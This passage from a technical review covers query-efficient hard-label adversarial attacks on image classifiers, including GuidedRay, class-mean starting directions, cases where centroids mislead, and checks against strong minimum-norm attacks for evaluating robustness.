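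4. Draw a line from the original image to the new point, find where it crosses the boundary, and repeat from there.

Suppose the input is at (0, 0), the target class begins where the first coordinate reaches 3, and the target-class image is at (6, 8). The line from the input to the image crosses the boundary at (3, 4), a distance of 5 from the input, although the shortest distance to the boundary is 3. A step of 1 from the crossing, at right angles to the boundary, leads to (4, 4). The line from the input to that point crosses at (3, 3), a distance of 4.2. Repeating the step from there gives a crossing at (3, 2.25), a distance of 3.75.

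Each round takes many queries because the attacker has to estimate the boundary's normal from labels. For a flat boundary in d dimensions, the cosine between the true normal and an estimate from n queries is about √(a/(1 + a)), where a = 2n/(πd). With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, 100 queries give a cosine of only 0.14, and 1,000 give 0.41. Liu and colleagues save queries by using only smooth, low-frequency offsets, which reduces the number of dimensions. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) developed another way to estimate the boundary's direction from labels, and their attack became a standard baseline.

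Starting from a target-class image closer to the input doesn't necessarily produce a closer adversarial example. Liu and colleagues attacked one photograph of a school bus with nine different target images, using about 100,000 queries for each. The nearest target image was 0.122 from the photograph and the farthest 0.211, but both led to a final distance of 0.00031. Nine runs on one photograph are little evidence, but they give no reason to prefer a class mean just because it is closer to the input than most individual images.

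The direction from one image to another is also a poor attack direction in general. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) identified 200 directions to which a CIFAR-10 network was especially sensitive. Projecting onto those directions preserved 64% of the length of adversarial perturbations, 25% for random noise and 10% for the difference between two images. Interpolation therefore moves an image mostly in directions that hardly affect the network, and interpolation toward a class mean probably does too.

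### Starts that use edges or another network

Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, improve on plain interpolation. They start with the target-class image and move its smooth areas toward the original image, while mostly preserving its edges, which help it keep its label. On four ImageNet networks, their attack needed an average of 251 queries to reduce the distance between the images by 60%, while the next-fastest attack needed 845. This method would probably work badly with a class mean, because an average of many photographs has few sharp edges to preserve.

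An attacker who has a network similar to the target can take the first direction from that network's gradient. In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10, accepting any wrong label. After 100 queries, their attack had succeeded on 38.4% of images, compared with 8.5% for the best of the other attacks. The advantage nearly disappeared on an adversarially trained version of the same network, where the success rates after 1,000 queries were 22.5% for their attack and 22.1% for HopSkipJumpAttack.

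### Sign directions and the one-query test

*GuidedRay*, by Fei Yuan and colleagues, needs no second network. It takes its directions from examples of the target class and limits the largest change to any pixel value. Since the strongest ℓ∞ perturbations often change every pixel by the full amount allowed, the attack considers only directions made of +1s and −1s. For an input x and a target-class example a, the direction is

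d = sign(a − x)

This brightens every pixel that is brighter in a and darkens every pixel that is darker. Because the direction doesn't depend on how much the pixels differ, the path usually misses a and may never reach the target class. Plain interpolation toward a always reaches it, so GuidedRay loses a guaranteed starting point in exchange for a direction that suits the ℓ∞ limit better.

The attack tests each direction with a single query, at the same ℓ2 distance from x as the example. Suppose x = (0.2, 0.3, 0.9) and the example is a = (0.8, 0.4, 0.4). The direction is (+1, +1, −1) and the images are 0.79 apart, so each pixel changes by 0.79/√3 ≈ 0.45. The attack queries the model at (0.65, 0.75, 0.45). The second pixel is much brighter than in the example, because every pixel changes by the same amount, whether the two images differ there by 0.1 or 0.6.

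If the model returns the target class, GuidedRay uses binary search to find the nearest point on this path that has the target label. If the model returns any other class, the attack discards the direction, although a different distance might have worked. The attack then makes a new candidate by adding noise to a target-class example, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colors. If the attack has several examples, it also varies which one it uses.

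Once a direction passes, the attack refines it with the search procedure from RayS. It reverses the direction's sign at every pixel at once, then in each half of the image, then in each quarter, and so on, keeping a reversal only if it shortens the distance to the decision boundary.

### Whether class information helps

Yuan and colleagues compared directions from target-class examples with directions from randomly chosen images of other classes. They used 5,000 inputs per dataset and queried 200 points along each path, with changes of up to the full pixel range. The table shows how often the path reached the target class.

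| Dataset | Example of another class | Example of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

Class information helped on all three datasets. It helped most on ImageNet, which has the most classes that a path could reach by mistake, and made success about 19 times as likely there. These rates don't measure how often an attack would succeed, because a path counted as a success even if it reached the target only after a change large enough to ruin the image.

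The absolute rates are also uncertain. In a separate experiment on the same three datasets, the one-query test accepted 42.7%, 37.9% and 47.2% of directions from target-class examples. These rates are higher than those in the table, but they should be lower, because a direction that passes at one distance should nearly always pass when the attacker checks 200 distances. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but one possible reason is that the 200-point scan kept pixel values within the permitted range, while the formula for the one-query test does not. The comparison within the table is more reliable than either set of rates.

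### Why varied candidates help

In a second experiment, Yuan and colleagues tested whether it helps to try directions that differ from one another. For CIFAR-10, they started with one direction from a target-class example, then made others by adding noise to the example, mixing it with another example or replacing it. They sorted the candidates by how many signs differed from the first direction and tested sets of 200.

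| Candidates | Signs changed | Average cosine between directions | Directions that reached the target | Sets with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least varied | 3% | 0.91 | 38.1% | 73% |
| Medium | 26% | 0.50 | 39.4% | 92% |
| Most varied | 43% | 0.32 | 40.3% | 98% |

When the directions in a set varied more, individual directions were barely more likely to succeed, but the set was much more likely to contain at least one that did. If each of 200 directions had an independent 38% chance of success, almost every set would contain a successful one. Similar directions tend to fail together, so trying another slightly different one helps the attacker little.

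Variety is somewhat harder to obtain in an attack than the experiment suggests. Yuan and colleagues used the model's labels to keep only candidates in the target class, and some of the variety came from additional target-class examples.

### Results by query budget

In the main experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared GuidedRay with five other attacks, including RayS and HopSkipJumpAttack, on 1,000 images per dataset with random target classes. The limit on pixel changes was 0.03 for the two CIFAR datasets and 0.2 for ImageNet. A change of 0.2, or about 51/255, is easily visible and far above the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255.

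| Dataset and attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best other attack | 5.2% | 14.1% | 41.5% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-10, GuidedRay with 1 example | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10, GuidedRay with 10 examples | 15.3% | 36.2% | 78.4% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100, best other attack | 0.5% | 1.8% | 11.5% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-100, GuidedRay with 1 example | 2.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% | 30.4% |
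| CIFAR-100, GuidedRay with 50 examples | 5.4% | 13.3% | 34.2% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet, best other attack | 15.0% | 18.3% | 27.1% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet, GuidedRay with 1 example | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet, GuidedRay with 30 examples | 36.2% | 50.9% | 71.3% | 77.4% |

On the CIFAR datasets, GuidedRay's relative advantage was largest at small query budgets, as one would expect from a better starting direction. With more queries, the other attacks could make up for a worse start. Additional examples helped most on ImageNet, where they nearly doubled the success rate at 5,000 queries.

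To separate the effect of the starting direction from that of the refinement, Yuan and colleagues replaced the RayS procedure in GuidedRay with random sign reversals. GuidedRay's success rate on CIFAR-100 at 5,000 queries fell from 30.4% to 23.2%, still far above the original RayS's 3.0%. They also started RayS from a single direction taken from a target-class example and kept the rest of the attack unchanged. This improved RayS only modestly, so most of GuidedRay's advantage came from generating and testing many directions.

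Adversarial training blocked nearly all of these attacks. On two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with standard adversarial training and the other with TRADES, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images after 5,000 queries, while the next best attack succeeded on 1.3%. Directions from class examples therefore kept their relative advantage on robust networks.

### A class mean as the starting point

There seems to be no published test of using a class mean as the starting direction for an attack on an ordinary image network that returns only labels. The closest is the mean attack, but Sitawarin and Wagner tested it only on nearest-neighbor classifiers, counted any wrong label as a success, and didn't compare success rates at different query budgets.

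In theory, a mean has an advantage over a single example because it contains less noise. In the earlier Gaussian model with 3,072 dimensions, an input has to move about 39σ toward a random example of the other class to reach the boundary, compared with 28σ toward that class's mean and 3σ along the mean-difference direction. The advantage is probably much smaller for real networks because their boundaries are tilted.

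The main disadvantage of a mean is that it gives only one direction. If that direction fails, the attacker has to find another, and averages of different groups of images are too similar to provide much variety. In the same Gaussian model, the directions from an input to two random examples have a cosine of about 0.5. With averages of ten examples each, the cosine rises to 0.91, as high as in the least varied sets above. Cluster centroids or local prototypes could provide several directions with less noise than single examples, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test those either.

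A network may also assign the average of a class's images to a different class. In an experiment with ImageNet networks, Fawzi and colleagues mixed random images that had the same predicted label. Mixtures of two images kept the label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified images of ships stayed in the "ship" class. These experiments used random mixtures and pairs, so they don't show how a network would label the mean of a whole class.

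Other ways of combining images may keep the label better than a plain average does. In *On Defining Neural Averaging*, Lee and Ngo (2025) used an optimizer to repeatedly adjust random noise toward the training images of one CIFAR-100 class. A vision transformer correctly classified 95% of the resulting willow tree images and 82% of the maple tree images. Since each random start gives a different image, an attacker could use this method to produce several candidates.

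The class mean's label matters most for interpolation, because binary search needs an endpoint that the model assigns to the target class. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a similar problem with artificially constructed starting points, which occasionally miss the target class and need up to 50 optimization steps to correct. An attacker using a class mean could instead mix in a real target-class example until the model predicts the target class.

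GuidedRay doesn't require the averaged image to have the target label, because it queries a different point. An attacker who already has several examples could therefore add their mean to the list of candidates using one more query.

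## Data on which centroids mislead, and how to notice a misled search

A class mean gives no useful direction when the classes differ in something other than their averages. Small constructed examples show this best, because one can work out by hand where the search goes and the true distance to the boundary.

### Classes with the same mean

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that lie on concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. The inputs cover each sphere evenly, so both class means are at the shared center and there is no mean-difference direction.

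Suppose a classifier puts its boundary halfway between the spheres, at a radius of 1.15. The shortest path to the boundary is 0.15 long and runs straight outward from the inner sphere or straight inward from the outer one. The centroid direction always points inward. This is the best direction for an input on the outer sphere, but it moves an input on the inner sphere away from the boundary, so that input reaches the center with its label unchanged. A researcher who tested only inputs from the outer sphere would conclude that centroids work perfectly.

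Averages of real samples never coincide exactly. In 500 dimensions, with 5,000 examples per class, the two estimated means would be about 0.02 apart by chance, so the attacker could still compute a direction from one to the other. Moving an input on the inner sphere in that direction would typically take it across the boundary after about 0.57, almost four times the shortest distance. To check for this problem, the attacker can split the training data in half and compute the mean difference from each half. If the cosine between the two differences is near 0, both are mostly noise.

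A checkerboard causes the same problem in two dimensions. Let class A have groups at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are at the origin. If the classifier picks the class of the nearest group, its boundary consists of the two axes, and an input at (1, 1) can reach it by moving 1 down or 1 to the left. A walk toward B's mean follows the diagonal and touches the boundary only at the origin, after a distance of 1.41. If it continues in the same direction, it enters the region around (−1, −1), which also belongs to class A.

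A trained network's boundary rarely passes exactly through such a crossing point. It more likely joins one class's two regions near the origin, and the walk succeeds only if that class is B. Using cluster centers or local averages usually solves the problem, but the local average may still be near the origin for an input equally far from both of B's groups.

### Other classes along the path

A mean may also lie inside a different class. Suppose class A is at (0, 0), class C is at (4, 0), and class B has two equal groups at (4, 3) and (4, −3). B's mean is (4, 0), in the middle of class C. An input at (0, 0) that moves toward this mean enters class C after a distance of 2 and never reaches class B. It could reach class B by moving just over 2.5 toward (4, 3).

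This counts as a failure only if the attacker needs the label B, because an attacker who accepts any wrong label has found the nearest error, though only by luck.

A small group of examples can make the label change several times along one line. Suppose class A has groups at 0 and 6, and class B has 10% of its examples at 3 and the rest at 10, so B's mean is 9.3. As an input moves from 0 toward that mean, its label changes to B at 1.5, back to A at 4.5, and to B again at 8. The midpoint, 4.65, has the label A, so binary search misses the first change. After five queries, it returns an adversarial example at about 8.1, more than five times as far away as the nearest one.

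### Nearest-centroid accuracy as a cheap check

The accuracy of the nearest-centroid classifier measures how well the class means distinguish the classes. Computing it takes one pass through the data and no access to the model. The accuracy would be close to the 50% expected by chance on the concentric spheres and the checkerboard.

For handwritten digits, the course page *Machine Learning (Part 2)* reports an accuracy of 82.03%. *non neural*, a personal web page, reports 82% on MNIST for a close variant that scales the vectors to the same length and picks the class mean with the highest dot product. Without scaling, accuracy fell to about 60% because digits with more light pixels had an advantage. A k-nearest-neighbor classifier reached over 97% on the same images, so the averages lose a lot of information even on MNIST.

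Class means do worse on photographs. In *Class Mean Vectors, Self-Monitoring and Self learning for Neural Classifiers*, Wong (2019) used scaled class means as the weights of a linear classifier, which classified 46.4% of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each image was a vector of 400 numbers instead of the usual 3,072 pixel values, so accuracy on raw pixels may differ.

Wong then multiplied the class means by the inverse of a matrix that records how the 400 numbers vary together, which raised accuracy to 70%. A similar calculation tilts the best boundary between two Gaussian classes away from the bisecting hyperplane. Some of the gain may be overfitting, since Wong mentions no separate test images for this comparison. An attacker who saw a large gain on new images could infer that an accurate boundary probably has a large deviation angle.

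### Why high accuracy does not locate the boundary

Low nearest-centroid accuracy is a useful warning, but high accuracy doesn't mean that a trained network's boundary is near the bisecting hyperplane. A boundary can tilt a long way while hardly any labels change.

In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) identified a setting in which networks do follow the class means. They trained networks on correctly labeled images in which each pixel had probability p of being replaced by a random value, then tested them on clean images. At p = 0.75, when people could hardly recognize the training images, the networks still classified about 80–90% of MNIST digits correctly.

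For very wide networks and p close to 1, they proved that the main part of the score for class i is proportional to

x · (μ_i − μ_G)

where x is the test image and μ_G is the average of all training images. The difference between two class scores then depends on x only through x · (μ_i − μ_j), so the shortest path to the boundary runs along the mean-difference direction.

The average outputs of real networks agreed almost exactly with this formula at p = 0.97, but began to depart from it below about p = 0.9. Ordinary training uses clean images, which are far from the range where the formula holds. The nearest-centroid accuracy of the clean data is the same for every p, so it can't be used to tell whether a network follows the class means.

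Gilmer and colleagues give an even clearer example of an accurate network with a misplaced boundary. They trained a network whose boundary on the sphere data is always an ellipsoid around the center. The network makes no errors only if the ellipsoid stays between the two spheres, so each of its 500 semi-axes must be between 1 and 1.3 long. After training on a million examples, the network made no errors on 20 million new inputs, but more than half of the semi-axes were outside that range. These errors in length nearly always cancel out for a random input, but an attacker can move the input along a single bad axis.

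### When the true label changes too

Moving an image far toward another class's mean may change its true label, in which case the result is not an adversarial example. The earlier Gaussian model is an extreme case, because an input becomes more likely to belong to the new class than to the old one as soon as it crosses the nearest-centroid classifier's boundary.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how often this happens within standard perturbation budgets. They define the smallest class-changing perturbation of an input x as

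ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : people give x + Δ a different valid label }

Any attack that uses a budget above ε*(x) may count a correct answer as an error.

To estimate how small such perturbations can be, they altered 100 MNIST digits to resemble another class. For each digit, an algorithm searched for the closest image of a different class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit toward it within an ℓ∞ budget. They counted a success if more than 70% of human labelers agreed on a new label. The algorithm succeeded on 21% of digits at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When they altered the digits by hand, the rates were 26% and 88%.

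For 87% of test digits, one network was proven to give the correct label and to keep the same label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It agreed with the human labelers on only 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of those altered by hand. The network had kept the original labels, as the proof guaranteed, but the alterations had often made those labels wrong.

The direction of a change matters as much as its size. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size did not replace the bird. Centroid searches are especially prone to changing the true label, but gradient attacks can do it too. In an example from Sitawarin and Wagner, their ℓ2 attack partly removed the stroke that distinguishes a 6 from a 5.

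A better distance won't fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, labeling each image by its nearest neighbor would always be correct. The practical alternative is to show people a sample of the altered images without the original labels.

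### A procedure for checking the search

A researcher can find most of these failures by running a few checks on perhaps a hundred inputs:

1. Query the model on the class mean and on several noisy copies of it.
2. Query evenly spaced points along the line to the mean, then use binary search only around the first wrong label.
3. Run a strong minimum-norm attack on the same inputs under the same norm, once accepting any wrong label and once aiming for the class that the centroid search chose.
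4. Compare the lengths of the perturbations and measure the angle between them.
5. Have people label the altered images.

The noisy copies in the first check show whether the mean lies well inside a region with its class's label or only in a sliver of one. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) measures this by adding Gaussian noise to an input and finding the largest noise level up to which at least a chosen share of the copies, usually 70%, keep the input's label. For large networks on MNIST and ImageNet, this level was much lower for adversarial examples than for natural images. A class mean with a similarly low level would be an unreliable endpoint for a search.

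Scanning the line takes more queries than binary search but is more reliable when the label changes more than once. In the example with groups at 0, 3, 6 and 10, ten evenly spaced queries would be 0.93 apart. The second, at 1.86, returns the label B, and five steps of binary search then locate the boundary at 1.5 to within 0.03. A scan will find any stretch of wrong labels longer than the gap between queries but can miss a shorter one. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) plots such a scan from a photograph of a goldfinch to an adversarial version of it, with the network's label at every step.

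Running the strong attack twice, once accepting any wrong label and once aiming for the centroid's target class, shows how much of the centroid walk's extra distance comes from the choice of class and how much from the straight path. Suppose the attack finds an error at distance 1.0 with any wrong label and at 1.2 with the target class, while the centroid walk needs 3.6. The choice of class then accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the straight path for a factor of 3, so trying more target classes would help little.

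The angle can help explain why the path is too long. Let δ_c be the centroid perturbation, δ_m the strong attack's perturbation toward the same class, and θ the angle between them:

cos θ = (δ_c · δ_m) / (‖δ_c‖ ‖δ_m‖)

If the boundary is flat and the strong attack has found the shortest path, then ‖δ_c‖ equals ‖δ_m‖ / cos θ. A centroid path three times as long as the shortest one should therefore be about 71 degrees from it. If the angle is only 30 degrees, a flat boundary would make the path just 1.15 times as long, so most of the extra length must have another cause. The boundary may curve away from the path, or binary search may have skipped an earlier crossing. If the centroid path is shorter than ‖δ_m‖ / cos θ, the boundary may curve toward it, or the strong attack may have missed the true minimum.

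Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.1 is much better than chance, but the path to the boundary is still ten times as long as necessary if the boundary is flat. For ℓ∞ perturbations, a simpler comparison is the share of pixels that both attacks change in the same direction, which would be about half by chance.

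### What a successful or failed search proves

Any successful search, even a badly misled one, gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, and further searching can only lower it. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation when they compare defenses. If a new defense looks weaker at every budget after a short search than an established one does after a longer search, they can reject the new defense without searching further.

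A failed centroid search shows only that the queried points on one line were not errors. Random testing cannot rule out errors elsewhere either. Gilmer and colleagues tested a standard network on 20 million random inputs from the 500-dimensional spheres and found no errors. They then ran projected gradient descent along the inner sphere, which kept the true label fixed, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random inputs on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

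They also proved that errors on this dataset must be close even when they are rare. If a classifier gets a share q of the inner sphere wrong in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − q) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one error in ten million.

Gradient attacks can also miss errors. When Gilmer and colleagues used fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors, but they caution that some may still have existed. Finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no practical search can guarantee finding it for every network.

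### Choosing a strong attack for comparison

The comparison with a minimum-norm attack is reliable only if that attack finds a distance close to the shortest. *AttackBench* tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, allowing each up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored them by how close they came to the shortest distance any of them found for each image. The DDN attack ranked first for ℓ2 perturbations on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but no attack was the best on every image.

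APGD, a version of projected gradient descent, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm with its developers' code but only 26% in the popular library ART. ART ran the attack from five random starting points instead of one, which used up the permitted passes before it reached smaller budgets. Researchers should therefore report the library and settings along with the attack's name.

Scionis and colleagues combine several attacks and keep the shortest perturbation found for each image. The table shows robust accuracy at the usual budget for each norm, for the ImageNet model they present as their method's best case. They chose the attacks without using this model.

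| Search | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 34.5% | 20.3% | 53.9% |
| Combination, 4,000 passes | 35.2% | 16.8% | 54.1% |
| Combination, 8,000 passes | 32.9% | 15.7% | 54.1% |
| Combination, 12,000 passes | 32.0% | 15.5% | 54.1% |

Under ℓ2, AutoAttack missed errors on nearly 5% of the images, so comparing a centroid search with AutoAttack alone would make the centroid search look better than it is. The largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models under ℓ2, on 10 under ℓ1 and on only 5 under ℓ∞, so it makes sense to run both for ℓ∞ perturbations.

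All the attacks in these combinations follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that these attacks don't faithfully evaluate defenses that hide gradients or contain non-differentiable steps. A centroid walk that uses only labels doesn't have this weakness. If it finds a closer error than the gradient attacks, the researcher should suspect that the gradients are misleading and add attacks that don't need gradients. Scionis and colleagues' method allows this because it requires only the distance each attack finds for each image.
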